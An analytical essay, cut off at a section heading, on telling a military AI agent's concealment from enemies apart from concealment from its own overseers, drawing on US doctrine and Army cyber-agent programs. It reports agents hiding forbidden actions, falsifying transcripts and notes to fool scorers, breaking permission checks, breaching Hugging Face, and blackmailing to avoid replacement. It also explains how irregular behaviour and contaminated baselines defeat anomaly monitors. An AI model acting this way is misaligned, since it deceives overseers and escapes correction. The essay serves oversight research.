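# Telling an AI Agent's Concealment from the Enemy Apart from Concealment from Its Own Overseers

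## Military concealment, the AI agents that practice it, and who watches them

Armed forces hide their plans and movements from their enemies. They encrypt messages, disguise their identities, conceal their capabilities and remove traces of their actions. Cyber units do the same inside computer networks, and the US Army has begun to build AI agents for cyber work. These agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction.

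A military AI agent that hides from the enemy is harder for its own side to oversee. In an ordinary company, an agent that disguised its traffic or deleted its logs would alarm whoever noticed, because honest work there rarely requires either. An agent inside an enemy's network may be under orders to do both every day, so its overseers cannot treat hiding alone as a warning sign. They have to work out whom the agent is hiding from, and sometimes they will not be able to.

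### Operations security, cover and deception

US military doctrine separates three practices that an outsider might all call secrecy. The 6 January 2016 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (Joint Publication 3-13.3), which replaced a 2012 edition, covers all three.

Operations security (OPSEC) is a process for working out which facts an adversary needs, how the adversary could learn them, and what to do about it. The Joint Chiefs call these facts critical information and define them as specific facts about friendly intentions, capabilities and activities that an adversary needs to act effectively. Even an unclassified fact, such as the day and hour a unit will leave from the local airport, can be critical. An adversary often cannot observe such facts directly and has to infer them from indicators, which are friendly actions it can detect and material it can find in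 open sources.

Planners go through five steps. They identify the critical information, analyze the threat, look for vulnerabilities, assess the risk, and apply countermeasures, which are approved steps that stop an adversary from observing or correctly reading an indicator. Countermeasures cost resources, so the commander decides which ones are worth having and accepts the risk that remains. (Denying an adversary everything is, in the Joint Chiefs' view, seldom realistic.)

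The Joint Chiefs also tell forces to avoid patterns where they can, and to avoid drastic changes. An adversary who knows how a unit normally behaves can notice when it behaves differently, and the Joint Chiefs rate such contrasts as the most reliable means of detection. An agent built on this advice will be irregular on purpose, which will make its habits harder for its own side to learn too.

Cover conceals a person's or unit's true identity or affiliation behind false information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish it from operations security, which denies information without misrepresenting it. A crew that does not say where its ship is going is practicing operations security. If a sailor from that ship tells people ashore that he works for a fishing company, he is using cover, which always requires an approved cover plan.

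Military deception plants misleading information so that the adversary makes a wrong decision. For example, a force might set up inflatable tanks opposite a beach where it will not land. Operations security supports the deception by withholding information that would expose it.

All of these definitions concern concealment from an adversary. The Joint Chiefs tie cover to official duties, authorized activities and lawful operations, so using a false identity to get past an enemy's guards does not authorize anyone to lie to headquarters. A force that practices operations security (OPSEC) also continues to monitor itself. The National Security Agency monitors military communications, within legal limits, partly to find out what friendly units are revealing. Teams of outside experts survey operations by simulating an adversary's intelligence service, and the manager of a unit's OPSEC program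 coordinates with counterintelligence and security staff. These practices assume that the people involved know the difference between an enemy and an inspector. Doctrine from 2016 cannot establish whether an AI agent will act on that difference, which is an empirical question.

### The agents the Army has, and the agents it has asked for

Army Cyber Command leads the Army's defensive and offensive operations in computer networks. In April 2026 it set up a unit, Task Force Lexington, to build AI agents. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described the unit in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* as about ten people under an officer soon to become a colonel. They develop and train the agents and write the harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools and limits.

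The task force trains each agent for a job that a human would otherwise hold, to standards similar to those for human personnel, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. The first jobs included exploitation analyst and data engineer. By 12 October 2026 the command had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Eubank told a conference that he wants to use agents across missions to secure, defend or attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

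According to Eubank, the agents are closely supervised for now. They began in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and over time moved onto the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Humans check their work daily, retrain them where necessary, and stay in the loop on all of it. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," Eubank said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, he also said that so far none of the agents had strayed, and that the command plans to loosen the guardrails step by step.

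These are a commander's own statements at conferences, presented without outside evaluation. The claim that no agent has strayed also depends on the command's ability to notice when one does. That ability may be good on the Army's own network, where people read the agents' work every day, but it would be worse for an agent that sits on an enemy's server and rarely reports.

The Army has asked for such an agent. The program, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, is officially called the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command runs it with its own technology center and with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defense nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. CFIC has worked with the command since December 2020, and its mission includes "delivering cyberspace effects", according to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*. On 19 October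 2026, Sam Biddle of The Intercept published an account of ECHOTRIBBLE based on documents he had obtained, and other outlets also reported on it.

The evidence about the program varies in strength. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) examines CFIC's public records separately from the leaked material. Publicly, CFIC asks for a tool that moves through infrastructure by itself, identifies and neutralizes threats or targets, and "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no outside connection. In an example on slides from a 24 June industry event, the software starts on one laptop, looks for neighboring machines (an Apple tablet, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC), and builds a version of itself to suit each one. On its project page, CFIC also asks for stealth and a light footprint, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents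 that could strike enemy networks*.

The leaked documents contain the more specific demands for concealment. In answers to vendors' questions, the Army reportedly describes offensive missions as the program's main focus. The agents would report back as little as possible and hide any outside transmissions they had to make. They would destroy themselves when finished, ideally before the victim noticed them. Human operators could set triggers in advance that determine what to attack and where. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* adds that the Army wants "Self-Directed Behavior" with as little human oversight as possible. Both outlets rely on Biddle's report, so they do not independently confirm each other, and Stanciuc notes that her outlet has not seen the documents.

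The public record ends with the selection of a bid. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five of them presented between 6 and 8 October, and the assessment team picked one on the last day. CFIC has not named the winner and says a statement of work and a contract were still to follow. The June slides put delivery of a prototype around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, which fits a start in late May. Six months from the October selection would run to April 2027, so the November date looks doubtful unless the work is further along than the contracting. Help Net Security reports that nobody outside the program knows whether it has produced a working tool, and that Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions. The Army's request shows that it wants self-erasing agents but does not prove that anyone can build one that works, though Tom's Hardware points to experiments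 by Anthropic, an AI developer, in which agents could install themselves on other hardware and replicate across a network.

Eubank promised a human in the loop on all work, while CFIC demanded minimal human oversight. These positions do not strictly conflict, because Eubank was describing agents in use in October 2026 and CFIC was describing a future tool. But the same command is behind both, and Eubank has said how the guardrails will change.

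The Army wants something different from agents that defend its own network. Under Project Griffin, also called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, it asked companies for agents that respond to intrusions alone or with a human operator. The idea came from an exercise in which 14 companies considered how to answer thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks, AFCEA recounts. The solicitation requires a "complete and automated audit trail" for every action, DefenseScoop reports. It also requires a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. The Army can evidently ask for a full record when an agent works on its own network. The case for minimal reporting is that on an enemy network, a full record can itself give the agent away.

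Defense can involve concealment too. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, also plans "agentic deception", which would lure attackers away from the Army's most valuable systems and make them waste their resources elsewhere, The Vanguard USA reports. Such an agent would run its deception inside the Army's own network, where it would also fool the Army's defenders unless somebody told them which systems were decoys.

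### The friendly monitors

A friendly monitor is a person or system on the agent's own side with authority to observe it. Six friendly monitors matter here, and their needs differ because they make different decisions.

| Friendly monitor | What it has to decide | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to let the agent continue, redirect it or stop it | Where the agent is, what it has done since the last contact, and any departure from its instructions |
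| Commander | Whether the result justifies the risk, and which risks to accept next | Effects achieved, countermeasures used, systems touched outside the plan, harm to civilians |
| Network defenders | Whether activity on the friendly network belongs to a friend or an intruder | Enough to recognize the agent's traffic and servers, though not the content of its mission |
| Counterintelligence | Whether an adversary has captured or manipulated the agent, or an insider has misused it | Signs of tampering, a history of who had access, contacts that the mission does not explain |
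| Inspectors | Whether the unit followed its orders and the rules | The orders and approvals, and an unaltered record of events to hold against them |
| The model's developer | Whether the model itself has a fault that needs correcting | The model version, its instructions, and its reasoning and behavior where something went wrong |

Doctrine directly supports parts of this table. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make commanders answerable for how much risk to accept, and describe a security inspection as a check on whether an organization complies with directives and regulations. Other entries follow from the duties of each role. The developer's place is the least certain, because CFIC has not named the company that will build ECHOTRIBBLE. The underlying model might come from another company, whose staff might have no access to a classified network, in which case the people best able to recognize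 a fault in the model would be the last to hear of one.

The Army also uses an AI-driven platform called Panoptic Junction to monitor its own networks. According to The Vanguard USA, Pugh says the platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent. That figure does not measure how often it would catch a friendly agent that hid something, particularly an agent whose ordinary behavior already resembles an attack.

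Someone with authority to observe an agent is not entitled to know everything about it. A network defender may be entitled to know that a certain server is friendly, but not which country's logistics it is being used against. Withholding the country from that defender is ordinary secrecy between offices. Telling the defender that the server belongs to somebody else, without approval for the lie, goes beyond that. Overseers therefore have to settle in advance who may see what. Otherwise an agent that withheld a fact from the wrong person could always have done so by accident, and nobody could say whether it broke a rule.

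### Concealment by aim and by effect

An AI agent practices mission-directed concealment when it hides information from an adversary to carry out an authorized task, and monitor-directed concealment when it hides information from the people or systems entitled to oversee it.

An agent means to hide something from its overseers, in the sense used here, if it hides the thing because doing so keeps them from finding out. It need not have feelings or a guilty conscience. Suppose an agent shortens its reports whenever the enemy is listening but writes them in full over a safe line. It is being brief because of the enemy. If it instead shortens them whenever they would contain something its operator had forbidden, it is being brief because of the operator, and will shorten them even over a safe line.

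Whether concealment was authorized matters, as well as whom it is directed at. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network without permission and covers its tracks there may be hiding only from the hospital. That concealment is not yet monitor-directed, but it is not mission-directed either, because no authorized task called for it.

A dual-effect action deprives both the adversary and the overseer of information, whatever its purpose. When an agent wipes its traces from an enemy computer, the enemy's investigators lose evidence, and so does any inspector who might have recovered the computer later. The action can serve the mission, keep the overseers ignorant, or do both. The last case is probably the hardest, because the military reason for the action will be true.

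Some information is lost unintentionally. A model may leave an event out of a report because its summary ran too long, or because a fault cut the connection. An overseer who finds the gap needs to know about the fault, but should not treat the gap as an attempt to hide something.

Mistaking either kind of concealment for the other does harm. Overseers who take mission-directed concealment for disobedience will shut down a working agent, perhaps when the people relying on it need it most. If they take monitor-directed concealment for good fieldcraft, they will keep trusting an agent that has escaped their control, and may well give it more freedom because its record looks clean.

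### Six actions in a logistics network

An invented case makes the distinctions easier to follow. A commander authorizes an agent to enter the network an adversary uses to schedule deliveries of fuel and spare parts. The agent is to find the scheduling system, study it and disable it when a preset trigger occurs. It reports to a command server on its own side, which stores the reports and logs the agent's activity. The agent takes six actions during the mission.

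1. It reports home in encrypted, irregular bursts. The adversary has trouble spotting the transmissions or reading them, and the operator, who holds the key, can read every word. Defenders of the friendly network see only some unexplained encrypted traffic arriving at odd hours, unless somebody has told them to expect it.

2. It removes its traces from the adversary's host, the computer on which it has been running. This comes close to the self-erasure that the Army reportedly wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. Any independent evidence of what the agent did on that machine goes too.

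3. It uses an approved cover identity, and presents itself to the adversary's systems as the account of a maintenance contractor. That is misrepresentation in the doctrinal sense, and the approved plan permits it toward the adversary.

4. It lowers the detail of the log on its own command server. The log still records that the agent was active but no longer shows each command. The server belongs to the agent's own side, so the adversary gains or loses nothing by the change unless it has broken into that server.

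5. It delays a report, citing interception risk. The adversary may really have been listening for transmissions at that hour. The operator, who waits without news and cannot redirect the agent in the meantime, has at first only the agent's word for it.

6. It leaves an unplanned intrusion into a civilian system out of its final report. On its way to the scheduling system the agent passed through the network of a small civilian firm, which nobody had authorized. The report covers the scheduling system and omits the firm.

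Experts raised the possibility behind the sixth action as soon as ECHOTRIBBLE became public. Tom's Hardware reports that Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked what path such an agent would take to its target. He also asked whether it might knock out an American water utility on the way because the adversary had set up its command and control there. In the invented case, the target is down and the final report records a success. The commander does not know there is a civilian firm to warn, and the host that might have shown the agent's route holds no trace of it.

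## How AI agents have hidden things from their overseers, and what exposed them

AI agents have hidden things from their overseers in laboratory tests and ordinary work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and used some deception. Deception here includes lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that lower the risk of getting caught.

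The catalogue cannot show how often agents hide things, because it includes only what somebody noticed and reported. Its cases come from developers' public documents, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. Rates have to come from researchers who set up the situation themselves, or from developers who search large numbers of transcripts. None of the cases below involved a military agent or a task that called for hiding from an enemy, so one would expect hiding to stand out.

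### Controlled tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers gave models access to email at invented companies and a reason to resist, such as a plan to replace the model or a goal that conflicted with the company's. Some models blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents. The experiments showed that models could act harmfully when goals conflicted, but the settings were mostly contrived and the researchers were not trying to measure concealment.

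OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes a study conducted with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task. They found this behavior in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The researchers then trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to report violations and to refuse and escalate when it cannot comply. Other researchers had independently built 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. On these, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

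The training had a smaller effect on everyday dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. In conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The researchers measured this differently, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

Even the large drop is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to hide things better can produce the same results as one that has stopped hiding them. A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. The researchers had built the situations and could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, and both helped them spot covert actions. An operator waiting for a report from an enemy network may not have either advantage.

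The rules would also need rewriting for military use, because they ban all covert action. An agent working undercover has to deceive the enemy while staying honest with its operator. The figures do not show whether the training would still work if the ban had an exception.

### Track-covering inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding before and after its limited release in April 2026, while an automated system searched the transcripts for misconduct. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic acknowledges "active obfuscation in rare cases with previous versions". In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions took an action they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to conceal it.

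One version of an AI model found the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. Instead of admitting this, it worked out an answer independently and reasoned that the figure it submitted should not be too accurate. Another version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to hide its changes. Both concealed what they had done from the people who would rely on their work.

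The model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, has more examples. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's completions, or single outputs. When asked to find security flaws in software, earlier versions occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as having been there all along. Another early version was told to change nothing but tried to post a comment on a code-hosting site and attached a false note saying this was only a dry run. When it could not get permission for the command, it claimed the attempt had been an accident.

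These rates are low, but a rate just under 0.001% would still produce nearly ten cases in a million interactions. They also include only the cases that monitoring found. Anthropic reports that attempts to get around restrictions, which appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions, were never subtle. That is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught subtle attempts, because the record would look the same if it had missed them.

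The company had tested an early version for 24 hours before allowing its use in internal coding tools. Those tests missed the most concerning behaviors, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Rare behaviors take many transcripts to find, and testers had trouble simulating very long runs. The testers did find that the early version was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without alerting a monitor. When researchers later examined the model's internal activity, they found signs of concealment during some of its misconduct, even when its written reasoning showed none.

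Anthropic found no clear case of such dishonesty in the final Mythos Preview, and nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents came from earlier versions. It also concluded in its risk report that the model cannot deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about it. Anthropic is judging its own product here, although it did publish the embarrassing cases.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This and related misconduct appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and was aimed at completing the user's task. Such dishonesty would matter more in a military unit, where an agent ordered to hide things from the enemy needs authorization for everything it conceals. Its overseers could not take its word for what they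 had approved.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had reduced the usual safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

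Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate by turning a shared internal service into a message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

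Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to pass anyway. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group.

The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's postmortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do.

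Neither motive requires hiding from OpenAI's staff. Even the message board is a doubtful example of concealment. One agent called it a "covert mailbox", but the agent that started it was asking for help with an impossible task. The board was misconduct because OpenAI had not authorized it, but the lack of authorization does not establish that the agents chose it to keep OpenAI from reading their messages.

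The evidence of concealment from the scorer is much stronger. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by a forbidden route. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in altering the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents did not appear to succeed in erasing earlier entries. OpenAI's scorer did not actually read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

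OpenAI's and METR's statements about the damage to the record are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two organizations may have meant different records, and an inspector would need to know which ones had stayed intact.

Trying to fool a scorer counts as monitor-directed concealment because the scorer is on the agent's own side and has authority to judge its work. The agents also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. They seldom reasoned about hiding from people, and only weakly when they did. In the clearest examples, they gave malicious material harmless-sounding descriptions that might have fooled people at Hugging Face or other targets, rather than the agents' own overseers. OpenAI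 likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. The incident is good evidence that agents will falsify a record to pass a test, but only weak evidence that they will try to deceive the humans in charge.

No agent told a human what was going on. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some decided that it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Their silence left OpenAI uninformed, but their reasons do not suggest that this was their aim.

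METR itself points out a weakness in the finding about humans. The investigators had far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, although that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, its summary of a plainly deceptive act did not make the deception clear. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

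### How the intrusion came to light

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the break-in. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows how much its staff had already seen.

On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance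 of the first one.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another security alert, about unusual account activity, led OpenAI to investigate its agents again, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two investigations were linked when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in.

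These alerts picked up scanning, an overloaded service and odd account activity, but not concealment. Hugging Face had found the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Investigators found the falsified transcripts weeks later, when they looked for concealment because it was one of the questions they had agreed to answer.

The cases inside Anthropic give more support to the idea that hiding stands out when the task does not call for it. A model asked for an estimate has no honest reason to make its answer less accurate, and a false note about a dry run does nothing for the user. The Apollo study defined a covert action as withholding or distorting information that the task needed, so covert actions conflicted with the task by definition. But the researchers had built those tests to find covert actions, and Anthropic was already searching its transcripts for misconduct. Hiding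 helped them recognize what they were looking at, but it did not have to attract their attention.

The alert of 27 June is closer to what a military overseer would face. OpenAI does not explain why its staff let the run continue, but plausibly it was because the agents were supposed to be attacking software, so some scanning looked like part of the job. Covering its tracks would also look like part of the job for the agent in the enemy's logistics network. Its overseers would also lack the kind of help OpenAI got from Hugging Face, because an enemy who finds an intruder is unlikely to share the evidence with the Army. The civilian firm on the agent's route might complain if it noticed the break-in and could work out whom to contact.

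## Why routine concealment leaves anomaly detection without a baseline

Anomaly detection means learning how a person, computer or program normally behaves and treating departures from that as suspect. Security teams use it because they don't have to know in advance what an attack will look like. The main alternative, signature detection, compares activity with a list of known attacks and tends to miss new ones. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI agent might hide things, which gives its overseers a reason to prefer anomaly detection. But if the agent hides things every day under orders, nearly all the alerts about hiding will be false alarms.

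### How an anomaly detector works

To build a detector, the overseer collects records of normal behavior, summarizes them in a model (the baseline), scores new behavior by how far it departs from the baseline, and chooses a threshold score for raising an alert.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, went through these steps with AI agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They were looking for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without any error message, and not for concealment. They collected trusted runs, which had demonstrably succeeded, and recorded the model's internal activity at each step as several thousand numbers. For each number they calculated the average across the trusted runs and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. They then scored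 each step of a new run:

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h is the list of numbers at that step, μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations, and d is how many numbers there are. The score is roughly how many standard deviations the step lies from normal. A run gets the score of its most unusual step, and it raises an alert if it scores higher than 90% of the trusted runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore accepted flagging about one good run in ten.

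Other records can serve the same purpose. *TraceAegis* (2025) models the order in which an agent normally calls its tools and flags sequences that break that order or whose calls make no sense together. With any kind of record, lowering the threshold for flagging a run catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones.

### What an alert is worth

How far an overseer should trust an alert depends on how rare the misconduct is and on how strongly the sign points to it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

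odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when the agent hides from its overseers than when it does not. If the sign appears in 80% of sessions where the agent hides from them and 1% of sessions where it does not, the ratio is 80. A sign with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two cases.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses the rule to explain why intrusion detectors disappoint. Its first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones and 1% of the healthy people test positive too. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the disease is.

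Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. Two intrusions, each affecting ten records, would account for one record in 50,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alerts would still be false. If the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real. Axelsson also doubted that people would tolerate half their alerts being false, because studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most would have lost faith in the device by then.

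He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by its ability to avoid false alarms. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Bayes' rule still applies to newer detectors, although they have changed a great deal since 2000.

### Ten thousand sessions

An invented example shows what happens when hiding becomes routine. Agents complete 10,000 sessions, and in 10 of them the agent hides something from its monitor. The overseer relies on one sign, log suppression, meaning that an agent has thinned out, switched off or deleted a log. This sign appears in 8 of those 10 sessions.

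| | Hiding is unusual | Hiding is routine |
|---|---|---|
| Log suppression in the other 9,990 sessions | 0.1%, about 10 sessions | 60%, or 5,994 sessions |
| Alerts in total | About 18 | About 6,002 |
| Real cases among the alerts | 8 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 44% | 0.13% |
| Likelihood ratio | 800 | 1.33 |

At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer could check the 18 alerts in three hours. Checking the 6,002 alerts would take about 1,000 hours and find the same eight cases. A reviewer who picked 6,002 sessions at random would find six of the ten cases on average, so the detector is only slightly more useful than random selection. Each of the 6,002 alerts raises the probability of monitor-directed concealment from 0.1% to only 0.13%.

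The agents misbehave equally often in both columns and differ only in what they do when they are behaving well. A more accurate detector, which can sometimes deal with Axelsson's problem, would not help here, because the agents did suppress the logs in all 6,002 sessions. If log suppression appeared in 80% of the innocent sessions, the likelihood ratio would be 1. Above 80%, an agent that kept its logs intact would be slightly more likely to be misbehaving than one that did not.

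Even the column where hiding is unusual is probably too favorable to the overseer. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs. Anthropic put the rate of knowing misconduct followed by concealment in earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview below one in 100,000 interactions. Both figures include only what the companies noticed. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the overseer would face about 125 false alarms for every real case, even if its agents had no orders to hide.

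### Detectors built for AI agents

Researchers have tested anomaly detectors on AI agents, mainly to find errors and safety violations. The agents in these tests had no orders to hide from an enemy, so the detectors would probably do worse on agents with such orders.

The weakest detectors already have likelihood ratios close to the 1.33 in the example. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), an AI model that judged agents' actions caught 52.6% of violations but flagged 38.2% of safe runs, a ratio of about 1.4. When the judge could see three steps of context, it caught slightly more violations but raised many more false alarms, so the ratio fell to about 1.2. A statistical monitor, which estimated how likely an agent was to commit a violation soon, caught more than 90% of violations with a false-alarm rate below 15%, a ratio of at least 6.

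Naagarajan and Streif's detector was about as good. A quarter of its alerts are real if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are if 1% fail, which again implies a ratio of about 6. At the example's rate of one bad session in 1,000, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first. They also had another AI model judge whether each run had succeeded, and it classified 99% of them as failures.

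Detectors do much better when they can learn from labelled examples of what to look for. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents work through puzzles whose correct steps software could check, then tested 25 detectors on the records. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct step. Guessing scores 0.5. AI judges given no examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and the best detector trained only on normal behavior reached 0.70. The best detector trained on plenty of labelled errors reached 0.88.

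Overseers of a military agent are unlikely to have many labelled examples of it hiding things from its commander. Even for ordinary agents, *TrajAD* (2026) notes a lack of datasets that contrast normal runs with bad ones.

### Why doctrine makes the agent harder to model

Military planners try to put an adversary's analysts in much the same difficulty. As the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe them, those analysts work much like an anomaly detector. They collect observations of a force, build a profile of how each activity normally looks, and watch for contrasts, which are differences between the profile and what the force is doing now. If equipment for servicing strategic bombers turns up at a fighter base, an analyst can see that something has changed without knowing the plan. Contrasts are therefore simple to use, and the Joint Chiefs also rate them the most reliable means of detection because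 they depend on changes to an established profile.

A force can make contrasts harder to find by having less of a normal profile. The Joint Chiefs advise forces to randomize how they carry out missions, including the timing, location and order of events. They also warn that a countermeasure can itself create a contrast. If a force suddenly camouflages a building it has always left in the open, it may reveal that it is preparing for action. Units should therefore keep granting leave as normally as possible before an operation. An agent that follows this advice will not noticeably change its habits when something important is about to happen.

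Irregular behavior also weakens the overseer's detector. Suppose an agent reports once an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A two-hour gap between reports is then 12 standard deviations above the mean, and almost any detector would flag it. If the agent varies its timing enough to raise the standard deviation to 40 minutes, the same gap is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and would probably pass.

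Unlike the enemy, the overseer may hold the encryption key, know the plan and have access to logs. Irregular radio traffic does not make those logs irregular. Routine concealment harms anomaly detection most for overseers who have to rely on outward behavior, such as defenders who see only encrypted traffic, or an operator whose agent seldom reports.

### Thin logs and a contaminated baseline

In the 10,000-session example, the overseer at least sees the log suppression. An agent that reports as little as possible and erases itself when finished may leave too few records to build any baseline. The Army could build one for the defensive agents it wants under Project Griffin, because the solicitation requires a full audit trail, according to DefenseScoop. But those agents would do different work on a friendly network, so their normal behavior would be a poor guide to what is normal on an enemy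 server.

Some records are also much more useful than others. Naagarajan and Streif's best single detector used the model's internal activity, which an agent in an enemy network would have to store or send home. A detector that compared the wording of transcripts was less dependable. With the same agent, it scored 0.805 when one AI model played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did, so its baseline evidently depended on what the agent was talking to. An agent in an enemy network interacts with the enemy's systems, which differ from one target to the next.

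Even a full set of records can be a misleading baseline if it already contains the misconduct. Axelsson warned that an attacker might gradually train an anomaly detector to treat his illegitimate activity as normal. An AI agent could do the same without planning to if it has withheld things from its overseers since its first mission, because withholding is then part of its normal behavior. Similarly, the Joint Chiefs describe enemy analysts adding a repeated activity to a force's profile even when they do not understand its purpose.

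The usual protection is to build the baseline from trusted runs, but someone has to decide which runs to trust. Naagarajan and Streif trusted the runs that succeeded. In the invented logistics mission, that rule would admit the run with the unreported break-in at the civilian firm, because the target is down and the report records a success. The break-in would then become part of the baseline for normal conduct. Success is a poor test of conduct in ordinary work too. Ma and colleagues found that between 8% and 30% of agents' errors, depending on the underlying model, occurred in puzzles the agents went on to solve.

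An anomaly detector can work with an imperfect baseline. Naagarajan and Streif's detector remained useful when about 30% of the runs behind its baseline were unlabelled failures. But they were studying failures, and an agent that always hid the same kind of thing in the same way would probably damage the baseline more, because the detector would learn that pattern as normal.

### Separate baselines for each mission

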